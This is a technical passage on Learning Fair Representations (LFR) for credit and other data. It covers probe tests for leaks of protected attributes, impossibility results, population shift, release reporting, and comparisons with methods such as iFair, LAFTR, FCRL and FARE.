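Training a linear probe also doesn't help when the two groups have equal average weights. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from language models' internal representations, proves that a linear predictor can beat a constant one only if the groups' average features differ. The proof covers convex losses, for which the loss at an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction therefore can't increase the loss. If the groups have equal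 average features, a linear predictor's average predictions for them are also equal, so the replacement is a single constant. Conversely, if the average features differ, a linear predictor with small coefficients in the direction of the difference beats any constant.

A linear probe therefore fails on the 200 borrowers, where the averages are exactly equal, although a small decision tree identifies every borrower's group. When Lz is small but not zero, a linear probe can still succeed if people's weights vary even less within each group. If every woman has a weight of 0.501 and every man 0.502, Lz is only 0.002, but a linear probe with large enough coefficients separates them perfectly. A useful set of probes includes boosted trees, k-nearest neighbours and a neural network with standardised inputs, with logistic regression for comparison. Running each probe on the original features as well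 shows how much LFR removed. Making one kind of probe larger may not help much. In *FairNVT* (2026), which tests representations from image models, increasing a neural probe from 3 to 10 hidden layers raised its accuracy by only about 1%.

The probe should be trained on data from different people than those used to fit LFR. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that after LEACE's erasure a fully fitted linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, whatever its AUC on new data. In their image tests, they fit the eraser on 80% of the training people, train the probes on the other 20%, and measure the results on a separate fifth of the data. They also keep all of a patient's images on the same side of every split.

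The German credit dataset is too small for this design. It would leave 160 people for the probes, with only 16 of them for choosing the best probe. He et al. require at least 20 from each class for that choice. The owner of a dataset this small can repeat the whole procedure over many splits, but the result will still be uncertain.

### Leaks among people with the same label

Even a strong probe can miss a leak if it pools everyone together. The protected attribute may be unpredictable overall but predictable among people who repaid, or among people who defaulted, which would let a vendor violate equalized odds.

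Some leakage of the protected attribute is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score averages 0.7 for borrowers who repaid and 0.3 for those who defaulted, regardless of sex. In the bank's records, 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid, so the mean score is 0.54 for men and 0.46 for women. To make the two means equal, the score has to treat men and women with the same repayment record differently. He et al. prove that if the label and the protected attribute are related, no representation can equalise the groups' averages both overall and within each label class and still allow linear prediction of the label. So when base rates differ, an LFR representation that has an Lz of zero and can still support a useful linear score must leak the protected attribute within at least one label class.

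He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After LEACE equalised the averages, a probe without access to the diagnosis scored below that AUC. Probes could still detect the tube within each diagnosis group, so an auditor who compared only the two scores would wrongly conclude that the images revealed nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

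The corresponding test for LFR is to give the probe the true label as an extra input and measure its AUC separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. A data owner can tolerate some leakage within these groups if they want only statistical parity, but not if they have promised equalized odds.

### An automated search for leaks

Cerrato and colleagues ran a much harder test in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They used AutoML, software that tries many preprocessing steps, models and settings and keeps the best, to predict the protected attribute from the output of eight methods, including LFR. They tested on six datasets: Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset, and one census dataset each from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because AutoML predicted race there much better from the original features than a linear model did, which makes race hard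 to hide.

The study required about 225,000 model fits, plus another 110,000 by AutoML. Using 15 splits of each dataset and 11 settings of the trade-off between prediction and fairness produces about 7,900 representations, so AutoML fitted roughly 14 models on each.

Four of the eight methods either add randomness or reduce the representation to a few discrete values. On these, AutoML's predictions of the protected attribute approached guessing as the fairness setting increased. On the other four, including LFR, AutoML stayed well above guessing at many or all settings. However, the decisions made from all eight methods' representations had similar combinations of accuracy and fairness on most datasets. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can make roughly equal decisions simply because it predicts badly, even when the representation still contains the protected attribute.

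The paper shows its results only as curves, so it's hard to tell how badly LFR leaked. It also doesn't explain how the single trade-off setting translates into Ax, Ay and Az. If the fairness term was too small to have any effect, as it seems to have been in AIF360's older notebook, the leak may be due more to the weights than to the method.

The test also covers only one form of LFR output. Cerrato and colleagues used AIF360's implementation, which returned the same continuous values on every call, probably reconstructions. They comment that the 2013 formulation looks discrete and random. Their results are therefore a strong warning about the data AIF360 releases, but they do not measure the risk of releasing a single random draw.

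### Does the mapping remove any information?

Cerrato and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect leaks. If a network gives different outputs to any two people with different features, a table could in principle convert each output back into the original features, so the outputs contain exactly as much information about the protected attribute as the features did. They state this as a theorem about deterministic networks whose activation functions (the non-linear functions applied after each weighted sum) are one-to-one.

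Like the activation functions, the weighted sums can give different people the same output. A layer that outputs only savings plus income can't distinguish someone with savings of 1 and an income of 2 from someone with savings of 2 and an income of 1. According to the paper, different people always get different outputs, even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. That is plausible for a finite dataset, where exact ties are rare, but not for a whole population.

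LFR's softmax falls outside the theorem for another reason. The theorem assumes the activation function acts on each number separately, while the softmax divides by a sum over all the prototypes. The theorem's conclusion can still hold for LFR.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on the number of prototypes. If there are more prototypes than features, the membership weights normally determine every feature, as the earlier calculation with logarithms showed, so the mapping removes nothing. With fewer prototypes, LFR can remove information. For example, two prototypes that differ only in savings produce membership weights that don't depend on the "husband" column, so anything that only this column reveals is lost. Using separate feature weights for each group can reveal people's sex even when their features don't, because a man and a woman with identical features then get different membership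 weights.

The savings example with Ana, Bea, Carl and Dan shows how far Lz and the information in the weights can diverge. If the prototypes move from 0 and 2 to 0.9 and 1.1, the range of weights on the upper prototype narrows from 0.12–0.88 to 0.45–0.55.

| Prototypes at | Lz | Best balanced accuracy from the weights | Best balanced accuracy from one random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
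| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the prototypes at 0.9 and 1.1, Lz is low, but a probe that sees the weights does as well as before. It can identify Ana and Dan, and has to guess only between Bea and Carl, who have the same savings. The random draw does become safer as Lz falls, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the same person can get different outputs.

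This protection still depends on drawing only once per person, because repeated draws would reveal the weights. *FairNVT* found the same effect with random noise, where averaging several noisy copies made the protected attribute easier to recover.

### Using the data for another prediction

Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a vendor could use the representation for a task LFR hadn't been trained on. They removed age from the Adult features and fitted LFR with sex as the protected attribute and income as the label. Then they trained a linear model to predict age from the membership weights. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model trained on the original features, and its discrimination was more than 97% lower.

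The fall in discrimination is less informative than the accuracy result, because Zemel and colleagues measure discrimination as the gap in mean scores, and a small Lz keeps that gap low for any linear score on the weights, whatever the task. But the accuracy result is hard to judge without the size of the larger age class, which the paper doesn't report. If one class was much larger, a model that always predicted it might also have lost little accuracy.

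Testing on one extra task is also weak evidence that the data can be reused. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) explains why testing only on the original task is even weaker evidence. Someone could replace the whole representation with a single yes-or-no prediction for that task and get identical test results, but other vendors could do little with that prediction.

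Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark with four additional tasks for each of two datasets. One dataset covers 183,896 people from California, with sex as the protected attribute, and the other contains health records, with age as the protected attribute. They tested five later methods, including one called sIPM-LFR, but not the 2013 LFR. All five did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the original label and much worse on unrelated ones. On the health data, classifiers trained on some of the representations had larger parity gaps on weakly related tasks than a classifier trained on the original features.

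They then trained one of the methods, FARE, to reconstruct the original features instead of predicting the label. FARE did better on the weakly related tasks and worse on the closely related ones. They tried the same change on two other methods, which improved little. LFR already has a reconstruction term, but its weight, Ax, stayed at 0.01 in the 2013 search. A data owner who expects vendors to use the data for varied tasks has some reason to try larger values. They should rerun the probes each time, because a better reconstruction also preserves more proxies.

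Pouget and colleagues' rules for choosing test tasks would also work for LFR. At least one task should be nearly unrelated to the original label. On the original features, a classifier should beat the constant prediction by more than five percentage points and have a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5, so that the test can show both a loss of accuracy and a reduction in the gap. They train each classifier five times and report the average accuracy and the largest gap, which is sensibly cautious.

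A data owner who already knows several of the tasks can also use them during training. The overview *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that learn one representation from several similar tasks, with guarantees for new tasks of the same kind.

### When the applicants change

A representation can pass all these tests and still fail at a particular bank. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee statistical parity for every population. Their proof considers any decision rule that doesn't give everyone the same answer. Such a rule must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, one group's approval rate is 100% and the other's is zero.

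Lechner and colleagues give the example of a data owner who fits the representation to 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, for use at a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They say that the ratio of 80 to 37 is the one that matters for parity, and that the data owner can't know it in advance.

The ratio itself isn't the problem. By their own definition, parity compares the approval rates within each group, and these stay the same if a branch simply has more applicants from one group. What matters is which members of each group apply. Among the 200 borrowers, approving everyone who draws the upper prototype gave both groups an expected approval rate of 50%. Now suppose the branch's 80 applicants come from group A, where everyone has a weight of 0.5, and its 37 from group B. Instead of splitting evenly between weights of 0.1 and 0.9,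 30 of the 37 have a weight of 0.1 and only 7 have 0.9. Group A's expected rate is still 50%, and group B's is

(30 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.9) / 37 = 25%

The branch has a parity gap of 25 points, even though it uses the form of LFR output with the strongest guarantee. Even if the applicants were a random sample of both groups, there are so few of them that chance would typically move the gap by about 10 points.

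The theorem allows for any change in the population, even an extreme one, but most real changes are smaller. If a fifth of a group's members are replaced by different people, that group's approval rate can't change by more than 20 percentage points. The data owner can simulate likely changes by recomputing the average weights and rerunning the probes on existing test data from one region, one age band or the most recent year.

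Lechner and colleagues' other main result concerns equalized odds, and it holds even if the population never changes. Suppose a representation lets vendors predict two different labels perfectly, and base rates differ between the groups for at least one of them. Then some classifier on that representation must violate equalized odds for one of the tasks. (Labels that are exact opposites are an exception, though they hardly count as different tasks.)

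For example, suppose an insurer wants to predict from the bank's representation who will buy a policy. Regardless of sex, half of the people who repay loans would buy one, as would a quarter of those who default. The buyers would then be 30 repayers and 10 defaulters among the bank's 100 men, and 20 repayers and 15 defaulters among its 100 women. Since the insurer can tell from the representation who repays, it could make offers only to repayers. It would then reach 75% of the men who want a policy (30 of 40) and 57% of the women (20 of 35).

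Narrower guarantees are still possible. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the data owner knows the population that the decisions will apply to. Shen and colleagues describe their work as showing what is possible when the population doesn't change. In that case, a limit on how well the best possible probe can perform also limits the parity gap for every task, including future ones. For equalized odds, their limits are useful only for tasks whose labels the representation predicts well. Calculating either guarantee for a specific dataset requires a method with a certified limit, which LFR's weights and reconstructions don't provide.

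### What to report before release

A data owner who releases LFR output should publish:

- the form of the output (weights, reconstructions or one stored draw per person), the number of prototypes, and Ax, Ay and Az;
- Lz on test data, next to the values from shuffled group labels;
- the balanced accuracy of the best probe of each type, on the LFR output and on the original features, with the number of test people in each group;
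- probe results within each label class, if anyone will rely on equalized odds;
- balanced accuracy and parity gaps for the original task and several others, at least one of them unrelated, with the same classifiers trained on the original features for comparison;
- the population and dates the data come from, the changes in population tested, and the largest parity gap found.

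## Modified versions of LFR and other methods

A user whose LFR output fails the earlier checks should first rule out replaced labels and badly scaled weights, because either can make the output useless even when the method is sound. If the results are still poor, the best alternative depends on what is wrong with them.

### Similar people get different results

LFR's loss has no term that directly rewards treating similar people alike. *iFair* adds one, and removes the terms for parity and for predicting the label. It keeps the prototypes, the softmax and the reconstructions, and minimises

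λ · Σₙ (xₙ − x̂ₙ)² + μ · Σₙ,ₘ (d(x̂ₙ, x̂ₘ) − d(xₙ*, xₘ*))²

where x* is a person's features without the protected ones, and the user sets λ and μ. The first sum is LFR's Lx. The second is small when any two people are as far apart after the transformation as they were before it, leaving the protected attribute aside.

This heavily penalizes a collapsed representation. The four borrowers have savings of 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. iFair uses ordinary distances where LFR uses squared ones, so with prototypes at 0 and 2, Ana's savings become 0.54 and Dan's become 1.46. Counting each pair of people once, the second sum is about 0.01. If both prototypes are at 1, everyone's savings become 1 and the sum rises to 2. When Az is large, that second arrangement gives LFR a lower loss than the first.

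Ordinary distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so iFair limits how much membership weights can differ between similar people. LFR does not have this limit because it squares its distances.

The test against LFR used logistic regression on three datasets, with race as the protected attribute on COMPAS, sex on Adult and age on German credit. The table gives the results with both methods tuned for the best combination of AUC and consistency. The iFair results are for the version that starts with feature weights near zero on the protected attributes.

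| | AUC | Consistency | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, original data | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS, LFR | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS, iFair | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Adult, original data | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Adult, LFR | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Adult, iFair | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| German credit, original data | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| German credit, LFR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| German credit, iFair | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

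*iFair* overstates its method's advantage over LFR when it concludes that the method has significantly better individual fairness and equal or better utility. On Adult, the method's consistency is 0.01 higher than LFR's, but its AUC is 0.11 lower. On the harmonic mean of the two measures, which was the tuning target, LFR is clearly ahead on Adult (0.83 against 0.77), level on German credit and slightly behind on COMPAS.

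iFair has smaller parity gaps than LFR even though it has no parity term, probably because of the tuning. Neither AUC nor consistency measures parity, and the search range for LFR's fairness weight included zero. On 100 artificial data points, however, LFR had better parity, while iFair did better on accuracy, consistency and equal true positive rates.

iFair suits a user who trusts the records. If nobody marks "husband" as a protected feature, iFair treats the difference between a husband and an unmarried woman as real and tries to preserve it. *iFair* acknowledges that one should ideally consider such proxies too, but says that this usually goes beyond what the people specifying the protected features will do.

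iFair needs no label and no protected group chosen in advance, and it works for ranking as well as for yes-or-no decisions. But it can make rankings less accurate. On data from the German job portal Xing, iFair raised consistency from 0.93 to 1.00, while the rank correlation with the deserved order fell from 1.00 to 0.57. An employer who also needs a minimum share of women near the top has to enforce it afterwards with a separate re-ranking step.

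### The features don't show who is comparable

Both LFR and iFair measure similarity from the recorded features. This fails when the same feature values mean different things in different groups. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* gives the example of academic hiring, where successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. A recruiter may know this but would struggle to express it as a distance function.

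The method asks people for something easier, namely whether two candidates are equally deserving. If even that is too hard across groups, experts can rank each group separately, and the method then links people at the same level, such as the top tenth of the women with the top tenth of the men. These links form a "fairness graph". Each person gets a short vector z, and training minimises

(1 − γ) · Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wˣᵢⱼ + γ · Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wᶠᵢⱼ

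Wˣ is large for pairs of people with similar features, and Wᶠ is 1 for pairs linked in the graph. Raising γ gives the human judgements more influence. A further constraint stops the method from mapping everyone to the same point. Because z is a weighted sum of the features, a standard eigenvector calculation gives the solution, with no need for random starting values. The method can then map new applicants without any human judgements about them.

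Linking equal ranks applies the strong "we're all equal" assumption to individuals. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid, the middle-ranked man and the middle-ranked woman may not be equally good risks, but linking them in the graph implies that the bank should treat them alike.

In a simulation of university admissions with 203 features, a classifier trained on LFR's output accepted virtually everyone and had an AUC of only about 0.55. The comparison may have put LFR at a disadvantage, however. To give it the same information, the authors turned the judgements into extra columns, one for each of the 600 people in the training data. The test applicants had no such judgements, so a method that learned to rely on those columns would have lost that information at test time.

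In a simpler version of this simulation with three features, a classifier even had a higher AUC on the new method's output than on the original data. The "human" judgements here came from two logistic regressions, one per group, which had presumably been trained on the true labels. The judgements were real, and messier, for data on violent crime in 1,993 US communities. They were residents' safety ratings from a website, which covered about 1,500 of the communities. Agreement with the fairness graph rose, while the AUC and the consistency on recorded features fell.

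They also report nearly equal rates of positive predictions and nearly equal error rates on the crime data. Both can't be close to exact for a useful model, because the base rates are 0.35 and 0.86. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their rates of positive predictions differ by

0.51 × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the parity gap is 0.20. It disappears only if the model does no better than a constant classifier.

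Someone with few experts can start with a small number of judgments. In the simulation, judging 600 of a possible 360,000 pairs gave about 90% agreement with the graph and an AUC of about 0.95. But on the crime data, getting close to the best result took ratings for 30% to 40% of the training communities.

### The representation is too simple, or parity is the wrong aim

LFR represents each person as a mixture of a few prototypes, while neural networks can represent people in more varied ways. An early example is the variational fair autoencoder, published in 2016 by Louizos and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on LFR. One network encodes a person as a random vector, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs the features from that vector and the protected attribute.

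Giving the decoder the protected attribute eases the conflict in LFR between reconstructing the data and hiding that attribute. LFR can rebuild the "husband" column only if the membership weights reveal who is a husband, so a higher Ax preserves this proxy for sex. A decoder that knows a borrower is a man can guess "husband" without using the representation and be right for 80 of the bank's 100 men.

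Louizos and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy to hide the protected attribute. It compares the two groups' averages on a large family of non-linear functions of the representation, so it can detect differences in spread that LFR's Lz misses. The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on how well the networks model the data. Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, tried a reconstruction-based objective in their own method and found that it preserved accuracy well but also preserved the parity gap.

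*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) returns to the adversary that LFR's prototypes were meant to replace. Like LFR, its method, LAFTR, has weighted terms for the label, the reconstruction and fairness. The fairness term measures how well the adversary guesses each person's group. The adversary is trained to raise this term, and the encoder is trained to lower it.

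What makes LAFTR useful is that the adversary's task changes with the definition of fairness:

- For statistical parity, its score is the share of women it identifies correctly, plus the share of men it identifies correctly, minus 1.
- For equalized odds, it also sees the true label. The score is the same calculation among people who would repay, plus the same calculation among people who would default.
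- For equal opportunity, which requires equal rates for only one of the two labels, it uses only that label's part.

Suppose an adversary guesses "man" whenever one of the invented models from the first section approves an applicant, and "woman" whenever it rejects one. Model A approves 56% of men and 44% of women, so the adversary scores 0.56 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.12 for parity and zero for equalized odds. With Model B, the adversary's parity score is zero, but the model favours women among people with the same repayment record. For equalized odds, the adversary should therefore guess "woman" on approval, which scores 0.24. In each case, the score equals the model's gap. Madras and colleagues use this to prove that the gap for any classifier a vendor could train is at most the best possible adversary's corresponding score.

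On Adult, the version of LAFTR designed for a given fairness measure tended to be the most accurate when the gap between groups on that measure was small. Results were less consistent at larger gaps, which "Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" attributes to unstable training.

They also tested reuse more thoroughly than the 2013 paper. They trained the encoder on health records from over 60,000 patients, with age as the protected attribute, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten new medical conditions. The equalized odds gap was about 20% smaller on average than for a network trained directly on the original data. A representation taken from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions brought no such improvement on the new tasks. They compared their method with other neural networks rather than with LFR, so the results don't show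 how much better than LFR it is.

As with a probe, the data owner can't know whether they have trained the best possible adversary. Gupta and colleagues later tested what happens when vendors use a different classifier on Adult. They scored each method by the share of the achievable range of accuracy and parity it covers, with a maximum of 1. LAFTR scored 0.235 with logistic regression, 0.155 with a small neural network and 0.089 with a random forest.

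A network couldn't predict sex from the representations of two other adversarial methods until Gupta and colleagues standardised the columns. A network with the same design as the training adversary then predicted it easily. For a new project in 2026, LAFTR is therefore mainly of interest for its fairness definitions, and newer methods are a better starting point if vendors will choose their own classifiers.

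### The limit must hold for every vendor

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, replace the large adversary with a very small one. Their method is called sIPM-LFR, but "LFR" there is the name of the whole field of learning fair representations, and the method has no prototypes. It measures the difference between the groups as

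the largest value, over all a and b, of |mean of σ(a·z + b) in one group − its mean in the other|

where σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. For the 200 borrowers whose average weights match exactly, Lz is zero, but one such curve had means of 0.12 and 0.44 in the two groups, so the new measure is at least 0.32. Kim and colleagues prove that it is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions.

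When the measure is small but not zero, their limits apply, for certain broad classes of model, to averages of smooth functions of the model's score. A bank's cut-off isn't smooth, so yes-or-no decisions can still differ by more than these limits. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues on five new health tasks, sIPM-LFR was sometimes the most accurate method when a parity gap of up to 0.20 was allowed, but on at least three of the five it never got the gap down to 0.05.

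Gupta and colleagues limit every classifier by limiting mutual information, which measures how much the representation Z reveals about the protected attribute S. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives a simple version of their bound:

parity gap ≤ √( I(Z; S) / (2 · P(S = 1) · P(S = 0)) )

Here I(Z; S) is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries 0.693 nats. With two groups of equal size, keeping every possible parity gap below 0.10 requires a mutual information of at most 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information needed to identify everyone's group. Gupta and colleagues prove a somewhat tighter bound of the same kind. Unlike Lz, their bound covers decision trees, neural networks and classifiers built by vendors who set out to discriminate.

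Their method, FCRL, maximises

I(Y; Z | S) − β · I(Z; S)

The first term measures how much the representation reveals about the label *within* each group. This restriction matters when base rates differ between groups. In the bank's records, sex alone helps to predict repayment, so rewarding overall prediction partly rewards revealing sex. Among women, knowing that someone is a woman doesn't help to predict repayment. Rewarding overall prediction still reduced the parity gap, but accuracy fell much further than with the within-group term.

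On Adult, FCRL scored 0.309 with logistic regression, 0.307 with a small neural network and 0.303 with a random forest, while LAFTR's score on the same scale fell from 0.235 to 0.089. This is strong evidence that FCRL's fairness doesn't depend on the choice of classifier. The comparison didn't include the 2013 LFR.

FCRL adds noise to each person's representation, so it shares the drawbacks of LFR's random draw. The theorem also isn't enough to justify a promise to a regulator. Jovanović and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the quantity in such bounds exactly from a finite dataset, and that training uses approximations.

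Their own method, FARE, solves this because everyone in a cell has the same representation. Write p₁(k) and p₀(k) for the shares of the two groups that fall in cell k. The largest parity gap that any classifier could produce is then

½ Σₖ |p₁(k) − p₀(k)|

This is ½ Lz for people who belong entirely to one prototype. If the cells were "husband" and "everyone else", the first would hold 80% of the men and none of the women, and the second would hold the other 20% of the men and all of the women. The largest gap would be 0.8, the same gap the bank got when it approved only husbands.

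A decision tree creates the cells. An ordinary tree looks for splits that make each cell's labels as uniform as possible. FARE's tree minimises

(1 − γ) · Gini(label) + γ · (0.5 − Gini(protected attribute))

where Gini is 2p(1 − p) for a cell in which a share p has the label or attribute. It is 0.5 for an even mix and zero if everyone is the same. Splitting the 200 borrowers on "husband" lowers the average label impurity by only 0.013, from 0.500 to 0.487, but raises the penalty for separating the sexes from zero to 0.333. Any γ above about 0.04 therefore rules out this split.

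To compute the certificate, the data owner counts the groups in each cell using records that were not used to train the tree. They then replace each measured share with the upper end of a confidence interval and add a margin for uncertainty about the cell sizes. The resulting limit holds with 95% confidence for any classifier, provided that the decisions concern the same population.

In tests on census and health data, FARE's combinations of accuracy and fairness matched or beat those of several neural methods, and it ran in seconds while they took minutes or hours. Its best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of a model trained on the original features. People can also interpret the cells. For example, in a version with six cells, one held everybody over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. That version predicted high incomes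 with 75.1% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.005.

The certified limit can be far above the gap that vendors produce. On one new health task, FARE kept the measured gap to 0.20 or less with an accuracy of 79.3%, but the certified limit was 0.73. The limit is even looser on small datasets. By a rough calculation, with five cells and a validation set of 300 people from German credit, it would be above 0.5 even if men and women were spread identically across the cells.

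Jovanović and colleagues didn't compare FARE with LFR, and they note that LFR's probabilistic mapping doesn't fit their definition of cells. If the data owner released only the index of each person's nearest prototype, the mapping would fit and the certificate would apply to LFR too, though they warn that cells built without regard to fairness are likely to do badly. The leak study indirectly supports both FCRL and FARE, since random and discrete representations performed best in it.

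### One organisation trains the final model

A bank that trains its own classifier doesn't need data that are safe to hand to strangers. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, change how a random forest chooses its splits:

fair gain = gain on the label − gain on the protected attribute

Each gain is the drop in Gini impurity, which is rescaled so that an even mix has an impurity of 1. For the "husband" split, the fair gain is 0.027 − 0.667 = −0.64, so almost any other split would rank above it. The method can also protect age as a numeric attribute, whereas LFR needs age divided into two bands.

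Raff and colleagues compared their forests with the 2013 LFR results, for which they print figures. The table adds a reference row for a model that gives everyone a score equal to the base rate, with accuracy calculated using Zemel and colleagues' score-based measure. The Health figure in that row is based on the assumption that the larger class makes up 84.7% of patients.

| | German credit | Adult | Health |
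|---|---|---|---|
| LFR, accuracy | 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.737 |
| LFR, parity gap | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| LFR, inconsistency (1 − consistency) | 0.059 | 0.189 | 0.000 |
| Same score for everyone, accuracy | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Fair forest, accuracy | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| Fair forest, parity gap and inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fair forest was almost certainly a constant classifier, although it seems to come first on every measure. Its accuracy on German credit is exactly the share of good customers, and on Adult it is about the share of people with low incomes. When Raff and colleagues protected each of the other features in turn, the accuracy on German credit and Health stayed the same.

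These figures also make the 2013 results less convincing. On Health, LFR's inconsistency and parity gap are both zero, and its accuracy is about the same as a constant score's. On German credit, it is only slightly better than a constant score. Adult is the only one of the three datasets where LFR clearly learned something about the label while keeping the parity gap small.

The forest's higher accuracy doesn't show that it predicts better either. That accuracy appears to be based on yes-or-no predictions, which favours the forest. If LFR's nearly constant scores on Health were converted to yes-or-no predictions at a cut-off of 0.5, they would also be right about 84.7% of the time.

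The fair forest has no setting for the strength of the fairness term. Raff and colleagues present this as a convenience, but it means a user whose forest makes the same prediction for everyone can't relax the penalty. FARE uses nearly the same idea but lets the user set the strength with a parameter, γ.

Reweighing is simpler still, since it changes only how much each record counts. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) contains the most recent comparison with LFR. It studies differentially private synthetic data, which are artificial records from a generator that limits how much any one real person can affect the output. A privacy budget, ε, sets the limit, and larger values protect people less. At ε = 0.05, adding or changing one person's record can alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.05.

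They used Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias, and tried 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20. For each setting, they trained XGBoost, logistic regression and a random forest with 20 random seeds, and tested them on data from real people. They also ran every fairness method, all from AIF360, on the original data.

LFR made the most aggressive changes of the three pre-processing methods and had the smallest gaps. It often brought both the parity gap and the gap in true positive rates close to zero at every privacy budget, but accuracy and F1 fell substantially. Its results also varied so much between seeds that Angelozzi and Arcolezi left its confidence intervals out of the plots to keep them readable. In some runs, notably on COMPAS, one of the two classes disappeared from the transformed data and training failed.

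They interpret the small gaps as strong parity guarantees. Nearly constant predictions are at least as likely an explanation, given what AIF360's LFR does to labels, because such predictions also bring both gaps close to zero while accuracy and F1 fall.

Reweighing reduced the parity gap less but also lowered accuracy less. It did little to reduce the gap in true positive rates, as expected, since it only balances how often each group has a favourable label. It also leaves the sex column and every proxy in the data, so it gives no protection if a vendor ignores the weights. Standard k-nearest neighbours can't use these weights, so its users would have to resample the records instead.

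The disparate impact remover hardly changed the results in this benchmark. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to their uniform data preparation, which didn't meet the method's requirements. The remover is still worth trying on properly prepared data, because both it and AdaFair did better than LFR in the credit-scoring tests.

Post-processing gave the best compromises overall, especially the equalized odds adjustment from Hardt and colleagues and reject option classification. Reject option classification changes decisions only for people near the cut-off, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Both methods need each applicant's protected attribute at the time of the decision, which rules them out for many lenders. In-processing with Agarwal's method kept accuracy close to that of an unadjusted model but reduced the gaps less.

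### Choosing a replacement

| Need | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Similar treatment of people with similar, trustworthy records | iFair | No control over parity, and it keeps any proxy that nobody has marked |
| Expert knowledge of who is comparable across groups | Pairwise fair representations | Depends on the quality of the judgements |
| Equalized odds for data that go to outside vendors | LAFTR | Unstable training, and a stronger classifier may find what the adversary missed |
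| Similar fairness whichever classifier the vendor chooses | FCRL | Noisy data for each person, and no exact limit for a given dataset |
| A written limit on any vendor's parity gap | FARE | Needs a large dataset, and the limit can be loose |
| A cheap first attempt at parity in one's own model | Reweighing | Smaller effect, and the original columns remain |
| Equal error rates in one's own model, with group membership known | Equalized odds post-processing | Uses the protected attribute in each decision |
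| Fair decisions without using group membership when deciding | Agarwal's method or AdaFair | Both gave everyone the same prediction on some credit datasets |
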